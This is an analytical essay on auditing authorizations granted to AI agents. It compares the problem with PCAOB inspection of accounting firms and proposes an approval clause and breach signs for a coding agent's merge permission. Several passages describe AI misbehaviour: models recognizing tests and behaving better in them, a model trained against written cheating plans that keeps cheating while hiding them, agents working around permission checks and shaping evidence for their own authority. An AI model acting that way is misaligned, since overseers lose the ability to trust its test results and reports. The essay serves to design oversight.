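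In the 2025 review, METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might hold bad aims without spelling them out, so that Anthropic's tests would miss them. METR still agreed that the risk was low, so the pilot never tested what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the conclusion and the developer wants to go ahead, which is the hardest part of the arrangement.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

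In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it.

An embedded evaluator would have had an easier time than METR, because she could have asked ten people about the training pressure over a week instead of waiting for volunteers. She would also hear about problems that never reach a report, such as a test somebody dropped because it kept failing. In the merge decision, she might notice that the agent had written the incident summary, which nobody reading the finished file would know.

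The reviewer would also eat lunch with the people she reviews. American bank regulators have kept examiners inside large banks for decades and have worried about this closeness for almost as long. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. In his 2009 report, he described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks.

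The most likely problem is more innocent. Staff will ask a reviewer who knows the systems well and sits nearby how to fix them. She can tell them that a test is weak, but they should redesign it themselves, or she will end up reviewing her own work.

The value of embedding an evaluator therefore depends on the contract. An outside body should employ her, set her pay and rotate her. She should be able to publish her conclusions without the developer's approval, and the developer should have to give its board a written reason before cancelling her access. Without such terms, an embedded evaluator is in some ways weaker than METR was, because the developer controls her workspace and login as well as her information.

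### The gap in the AI rules

All of these texts are meant to separate evaluators from companies, but none of the provisions described above would stop an AI system from helping to decide its own authority. Even in Illinois, the model under review could select, summarize and explain the evidence that the auditor sees.

Illinois law comes fairly close to addressing the problem. A developer's safety framework has to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The auditor's report must list the "personnel" involved and any conflicts of interest they have, but a model isn't personnel. If the auditor used the developer's own model to read the files and draft the report, the model might appear only in the description of methods, if at all. AB 1405 might cover this case, since its summary includes any "other interest or relationship" that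 would impair the auditor's independence, but a court or the agency would have to read that phrase unusually broadly.

Brundage and colleagues' proposal could even widen the gap. They suggest protecting secrets by having AI summarize or analyze material too sensitive to show the auditor directly. This is sensible if the auditor supplies the model, but if the developer does, a model from the same family as the one under review might determine what the auditor learns.

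People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites research showing that so-called AI audits often lack any independent oversight. A drafter shouldn't assume that a rule requiring an "independent audit" covers the AI system's own part in the audit.

### An approval clause for the merge decision

The clause below fills that gap for the coding agent. It assumes a three-person committee whose members don't answer to the head of engineering and whose bonuses don't depend on how fast the company ships. At least one member should come from outside the company.

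1. The committee appoints the reviewing engineers and sets their hours and their pay for this work. Only the committee may remove one before her term ends. It must give its reason in writing, and the engineer may attach a reply.
2. The agent's team may ask the agent for logs, factual summaries and ways to prevent bad merges. Nobody may ask it to recommend the authorization, or to draft or edit the case for it.
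3. The reviewing engineer may put factual questions to the agent in writing, after she has recorded her own findings. She needs the committee's approval in advance to use any other AI system in the review. Every request and answer goes in the file.
4. Three people sign. The leader of the agent's team signs that the evidence is complete and states where AI helped to prepare it. The engineer signs an opinion that the evidence supports the authorization, supports a narrower one, doesn't support it, or is too poor to judge. The head of engineering signs the decision. No AI system may sign or use a person's credentials to do so.
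5. The head of engineering may refuse for any reason, but may not approve more than the engineer's opinion supports.
6. The team may appeal to the committee once. The committee may then appoint a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first opinion until she has written her own. If she doesn't support the request either, the team needs new evidence before it can apply again.
7. The engineer or the head of engineering may suspend the authorization at any time. Restoring it takes a new opinion.

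The second rule bans editing because people will otherwise paste in a rough memo and ask the agent to tidy it up. The agent may then make the memo much more persuasive, and nobody will remember which parts it changed. People can still use an ordinary spell-checker.

Suppose the engineer finds that 3% of the agent's changes were bad, but that none of the bad ones were documentation-only. She could support letting the agent merge only documentation changes on its own. The head of engineering can accept or refuse this. If the head wants the agent to have more authority, he or she has to persuade a second reviewer, which takes longer than pressuring the first.

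The fifth rule gives the engineer more power than a financial auditor has. An auditor can issue an adverse opinion on a company's accounts but can't stop it from opening a factory, whereas the engineer can block the authorization itself. This power biases her toward caution, because people will blame her if the agent takes the site down, but few will notice the hours lost if she is too strict. The appeal and a count of the good changes she rejects both help reduce this bias.

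Some developers that won't accept a veto could let the head of engineering overrule the engineer, provided that the head gives the committee and the board a written reason before the agent merges anything. This is weaker than a veto, but it leaves a record with one person's name on it, and most people think a little harder about a decision they have to sign.

The committee is still part of the developer, which pays everyone on it except perhaps the outsider, so the engineer's grade for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale is still 1. This is probably good enough for permission to merge code, because staff can undo most bad merges. A mistake would be much harder to reverse if the developer let an agent change its own safety tests or train its successor, so the reviewer for those permissions should be someone the developer neither picks nor pays.

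## Inspecting the reviewers and detecting breaches

A reviewer can do careless work even if the developer neither picks nor pays her, and her signed opinion will look like a careful one. Accounting firms used to deal with this problem by reviewing each other. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report about a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. For audits of public companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced these peer reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

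### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a US public company, so a firm that loses its registration can no longer do these audits. The threat is real, at least for small firms. PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates* (2026) records that 97 delinquent firms received notice in November that they were about to lose their registration.

The act requires yearly inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies, and inspections at least every three years for the rest. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that only six firms are currently inspected yearly. In one recent year, the PCAOB inspected over 200 firms and reviewed more than 880 audits, including audits of brokers, according to Accounting Today.

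Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky and concentrate on the hard parts, such as how a company valued a business it had bought. The audit firm has no say in the choice and learns of it only shortly before the inspection. The inspectors then question the audit team and read its work papers, which record what the auditors checked and why it satisfied them. They don't redo the audit. If the work papers don't contain enough evidence for the auditors' opinion, the inspectors write up a deficiency, even if the company's accounts turn out to be right.

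The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to contest it with the board. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the findings. The published report lists the serious deficiencies in Part I.A, without naming the audited companies. Criticisms of the firm's quality control, its internal system for keeping audits up to standard, stay secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. Otherwise the board publishes them, as it did on September 1 with parts of two older reports (PCAOB, 2026).

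The PCAOB can punish misconduct by fining a firm or a person, barring a person from working for registered firms, or revoking a firm's registration. The act set the maximum fine per violation at $15 million for a firm and $750,000 for a person, and inflation adjustments have since raised both.

Public companies and broker-dealers pay for this oversight through a compulsory fee. SEC (2026) put the fee for 2026 at $306.0 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million. This arrangement is better than the one between a company and its auditor, because the audit firms can't threaten to stop paying their inspector. Its weak point is that the SEC must approve the inspector's budget and the fee every year.

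### Whether inspection improves audits

Researchers have better evidence on inspections than on the consulting ban, because inspections didn't reach all auditors at once. Some governments, including China's, kept PCAOB inspectors out of their countries for years. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusted profits. The two groups hadn't differed in these ways before inspections began.

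Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) studied what audit firms did after inspectors criticized their audits of internal controls, the safeguards a company uses to keep its figures right. The firms went on to charge more and to fail the controls of more companies, including companies whose accounts contained errors at the time. Because those companies deserved to fail, the finding gives some reason to think that the additional warnings weren't just a result of auditors becoming more nervous.

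Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) studied the effect of inspections by comparing auditors and companies for which inspections began at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor became subject to inspection, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Their trust doesn't prove that the figures were more accurate, but they were risking their own money. On the audit evidence alone, the case for copying inspection is stronger than the case for copying the ban on consulting.

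Recent inspection results are harder to interpret. The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The share was still about a third at BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two firms inspected yearly. Across all inspected firms, the figure was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). For audits of brokers, the figure was 66% in 2025, down from over 75%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

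Kramer doubts that the Big Four improved that much in a year. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%. If the earlier trend had continued, the four firms together would have reached 14% to 17%, and the chance of a fall as large as theirs by luck would be about 1 in 14,000. Outside the United States, the trend was slightly upward. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found more audits with faults in 2025 than in 2024.

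He suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits he is speculating about a secret process. He notes that the PCAOB's chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from EY, and asks whether they stayed out of decisions about it. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cause was better audits, more lenient inspectors, or inspectors who happened to pick easier audits.

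Inspectors could have settled part of this argument by drawing half of their cases in a published lottery every year, because outsiders could then have ruled out a change in how cases were selected. An inspector of AI authorizations should use such a lottery from the start, and should publish how many findings in the draft report are missing from the final one.

### What critics say about its cost and value

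The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, stresses that a deficiency in an audit is weak evidence that the company's accounts are wrong. According to its *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts. The Center is right to warn against reading 26% as the share of companies with false accounts. But an auditor who confirms that stock is in a warehouse without visiting it has done a poor audit, even though the stock is usually there.

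Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, complained to a House subcommittee that partners often have to answer inspectors' questions about last year's audit in the middle of this year's. He also argued that companies now design some controls to be easy to audit instead of effective, though his target was mainly the act's separate requirement to audit internal controls. In a software company, engineers would similarly lose time for reviewing current changes when they had to defend past opinions, and teams that knew which records an inspector reads would polish those records.

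Inspection is also expensive. Dividing the PCAOB's current budget by 880 audits gives roughly $400,000 per audit, although the budget also pays for writing standards and enforcement. The inspector in the merge decision could be one outside engineer working a few days each quarter, which would cost far less.

### How PwC and KPMG broke the rules

Two of the largest firms broke the rules despite the overseer. In September 2019, PwC's US firm agreed to pay the SEC more than $7.9 million without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC found that PwC had provided barred services to one company it audited, by helping to design and install software for the company's financial reporting and by making decisions that belonged to the company's managers. The SEC also found that, in 19 projects for 15 audited companies, PwC had broken the rule on telling audit committees about non-audit work and its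 possible effect on independence.

An audit committee can't object to work that nobody has properly described to it. A developer's committee would likewise depend on how the agent's team described the agent's work. "Formatting help" might mean correcting a heading or rewriting an argument, so an inspector needs to see the agent's output itself.

KPMG's misconduct was directed at the inspections. The firm had been getting poor results, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Others at the PCAOB later leaked more. Knowing which audits the inspectors would pick, senior people at KPMG had staff go back over those files and improve them, although the firm had already issued its opinions. A KPMG partner who learned of the leak in 2017 reported it, and the firm told the regulators. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty. (The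 same case covered auditors who had shared answers to internal training exams. Some had even found a way to lower the pass mark.)

### When a model recognizes a test

KPMG needed a leak to learn which work the inspectors would see, but a model may be able to recognize a test from the test itself. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though worse than the people in the study. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. The Mythos Preview episode suggests that newer models may well be better at recognizing tests.

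The KPMG partners knew that they were cheating, but a model might respond differently to tidy, artificial problems without planning to deceive anyone, as a driver might drive differently with an examiner in the car. In both cases, the inspector can no longer predict behavior at work from behavior in the test.

She can measure the gap between the agent's behavior in tests and in real work. A statistical rule of thumb says that if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Suppose the coding agent passes 500 tests without working around a permission check. If the tests resemble its real work, its true rate of workarounds should be below 0.6%. If the ordinary logs show workarounds in 2% of tasks, either the tests are easier than the work or the agent behaves better in them, and the developer shouldn't rely on the clean result.

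It is safest to inspect finished work that nobody knew would be chosen, because an agent can't go back and be more careful with a change it has already merged. Somebody could still tidy the file afterwards, as KPMG's staff did, so the developer should seal it when the decision-maker signs, with logs that nobody can edit undetected. The list of cases to be inspected must also be kept from the agent's team and from any system the agent can read, since the agent may find it in a shared folder even if nobody leaks it.

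### How Washington has weakened its own inspector

Congress originally protected members of the PCAOB from dismissal without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and the SEC can now remove them at will. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021 under a Democratic administration, and has replaced all but one of the board's members under the current Republican one.

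In 2025, House Republicans tried to use a budget bill to fold the PCAOB into the SEC. The plan failed partly because it broke a Senate rule on what such bills may contain, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee that funds the PCAOB "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers." The 2027 budget is lower still, at $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

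In January 2026, the SEC appointed four new members to the PCAOB (SEC, 2026). The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY. That experience is useful to an inspector, but it also brings the familiarity that the rotation rules try to limit. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close the office that represented investors.

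The new board also dropped an outside check on the biggest firms. A 2024 standard would have required any firm that audits more than 100 companies a year to appoint at least one independent person to evaluate its judgments about its own quality control. In June 2026, the board proposed removing this requirement, and it announced its final decision on September 9 (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the removal on November 2, before the requirement had taken effect, according to *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (Vien).

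Logothetis defended the decision with an argument that supporters of strict independence could also make. He said the outsider would have had reasons to keep the firm happy, because the firm would have chosen and paid the outsider and been free to dismiss them. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Logothetis thought a real safeguard would need independent control over appointment and pay, which would be difficult to arrange for private firms. His diagnosis is good, but it supports changing who appoints the outsider at least as well as it supports having no outsider. George Botic, the one member held over from the old board, voted for the package but would have preferred to consider keeping the check for the five largest firms. An investor representative had asked the board to preserve some form of independent challenge.

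Logothetis wants inspectors to rely more on firms' internal assessments of their own work and to use them to decide which clients to look at, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could let them inspect more audits. In Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*, he denied any wish to hide findings in less visible parts of the reports. Relying on internal assessments may work well for a firm with honest internal checks, but it would be a mistake for AI authorizations, because the agent may have helped write the assessment and would then influence where the inspector looks.

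In March 2026, however, the SEC began hiring for its own enforcement group to pursue auditors. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, observed that the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, so firms try to "slow roll" them, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). The SEC's cases don't have that restriction. In November, the PCAOB created five specialized enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence," CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported. The SEC now uses that term for AI, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026).

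It is too early to say whether the new group will make up for the cuts. The SEC built it while the agency's staff was shrinking by 18%, according to Mondaq, and the agency brought 68% fewer accounting and auditing cases in 2025 than in 2024. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. These large declines coincided with leadership changes at both agencies, which makes better behavior a less likely explanation.

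A government can weaken an overseer it created without repealing anything, by appointing different people, trimming the budget, or asking for fewer records. The people who rely on the overseer may not notice for years. Audit committee chairs told the PCAOB that they use its reports to judge their auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. A softer inspection would make those auditors look better.

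A head of engineering who dislikes an inspection could do the same inside a company. The developer can make this harder, though not impossible, by setting the inspector's budget two years ahead, having her report to the board, and requiring a written reason for any change to her methods. For more dangerous permissions than merging code, it would be unwise to depend on a single inspector answerable to a single government, so published results that others can recheck are very valuable.

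### What an inspector of AI authorizations would need

The file on an authorization should show which model worked on each document and what it did. The label "AI-assisted" at the top of a memo doesn't provide this information. A useful entry would record that on June 3 the team leader gave paragraphs two to four of the memo to version 5.2 of the agent and asked it to tighten them, and would include the text before and after. That entry would also be proof of a breach under the approval clause for the merge decision.

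Kramer's article has a small example of good practice. In a footnote, he discloses that Claude calculated the 1-in-14,000 figure and that he checked it. He also offers to send readers the working, so anyone who doubts the figure can examine it.

People forget to record things, and some will leave them out on purpose, so the inspector should compare the documents' editing history with the AI system's usage log, which different people keep. If the agent received the memo at 4:10 and the memo changed at 4:15, somebody should have made an entry. Neither log will show an employee pasting the memo into a chatbot on their own phone, so the team leader's signature still matters.

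The developer should keep the records for as long as the authorization lasts and for some years afterwards, because a bad decision may not cause harm until later. The PCAOB, by contrast, has just cut the time that firms must keep their quality-control records from seven years to five.

An inspector checking the review of an AI agent can often rerun the original test, which a PCAOB inspector can't do with a count of last December's inventory. To make this possible, the developer has to keep the exact version of the agent, the tools it had, and the test code and settings. If the agent comes from a vendor that retires old models, the contract should require the vendor to keep that version available, or the authorization should end when the inspector can no longer run it.

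An inspector who reruns a reviewer's test will get slightly different results each time. Suppose the reviewer reported 2 failures in 200 trials and the inspector gets 9 in another 200. If the underlying failure rate were the same in both runs, each of the 11 failures would be about equally likely to fall in either one. The chance of two or fewer in the first run would then be (1 + 11 + 55)/2¹¹, or about 3%. That is a good reason to ask whether the reviewer ran the test several times and reported the best result, though it doesn't prove cheating.

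The inspector should be able to pick any file and question anyone involved, including the agent, without telling the team in advance. California's planned register of AI auditors can't replace such inspections, because people can't judge the quality of an auditor's work from a register.

### Who would bear the penalty

Fines and bans deter accounting firms and their partners because they have money and careers to lose. The coding agent has neither, so although its developer could withdraw or retrain it, these measures would repair a faulty tool without giving the agent a reason to hesitate next time, as a ban does for a partner.

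Retraining might even make breaches harder to find. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. If a developer penalized its agent for every breach in the log, the agent might learn to leave less evidence there.

The penalties have to fall on people and companies. In the merge decision, the first penalty should be automatic. If the inspector finds that the agent helped make the case for its own authorization, the authorization ends, whoever was at fault, and the team has to apply again with evidence the agent didn't help prepare. This removes the benefit of the breach without requiring the committee to prove that anyone meant to break the rule.

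If the team leader signed a false statement about the evidence and should have known it was false, the committee could bar them from submitting requests for a year. A reviewing engineer who signed without doing the checks should lose that role. These penalties are milder than losing a license, but the developer can impose them without a court. People who report their own honest mistakes should keep their jobs and their roles.

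If a regulator runs the scheme, the developer pays the fine, and the fine has to be large enough to matter to it. In 2019, PwC paid less than two hours' worth of its worldwide network's revenue. A developer that buys its agent from another company could blame the vendor, sometimes with reason, such as when the vendor hid a known fault. But the vendor didn't decide to let the agent write the memo, and a developer that could pass on the whole penalty would have little reason to watch its own staff.

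The penalty needed to deter cheating also depends on how often people get caught. Suppose the inspector examines a quarter of all files and would spot an unrecorded AI draft half of the time. A team that cheats has a one-in-eight chance of being caught, so the penalty must be at least eight times the team's gain, or the team will come out ahead on average. Since a company can't make an employee's penalty very large, it will usually do better to inspect more files.

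### Signs of a breach in the merge decision

Most breaches would leave some trace in records the developer already has. Each sign below also has an ordinary explanation, which the inspector should test before accusing anyone.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred words appear in the team's memo at once | Someone wrote them in another program | The agent's usage log for that hour |
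| The agent passes far more tests just after somebody edits them | The edit fixed a real fault in the tests | Both versions of the tests on the same known faults |
| Incidents move into the "harmless" category after the team files its request | Staff had learned more about them | A sample of the incidents, sorted again from the raw logs |
| The engineer's opinion repeats a mistake from the agent's summary | Both relied on the same faulty record | Whether she wrote down her findings before she read the summary |
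| The engineer approves long changes within a minute or two | She had studied them earlier with a colleague | How many planted faults she catches at that speed |
| The agent makes fewer bad changes during the review than before and after it | That month's work was easier | Similar kinds of change from all three periods |
| A manager's account signs the decision while the manager is on leave | The manager signed from a phone | Which device signed, and what else was running on it |

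The inspector shouldn't treat any of these signs as proof, because honest teams will produce them too. Suppose 5% of files involve a breach, and a sign turns up in 80% of those files and in 10% of the clean ones. Among 1,000 files, the sign will appear in 40 with a breach and 95 without, so about 70% of the files that show it are clean. Two unrelated signs in one file are much stronger evidence than one.

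The developer will also learn about some breaches from its own staff, as KPMG did. A junior engineer might see the team leader paste the memo into the agent, which the logs may never show. She needs a way to tell the committee without going through the team leader, and a promise that she won't lose her job for doing so.
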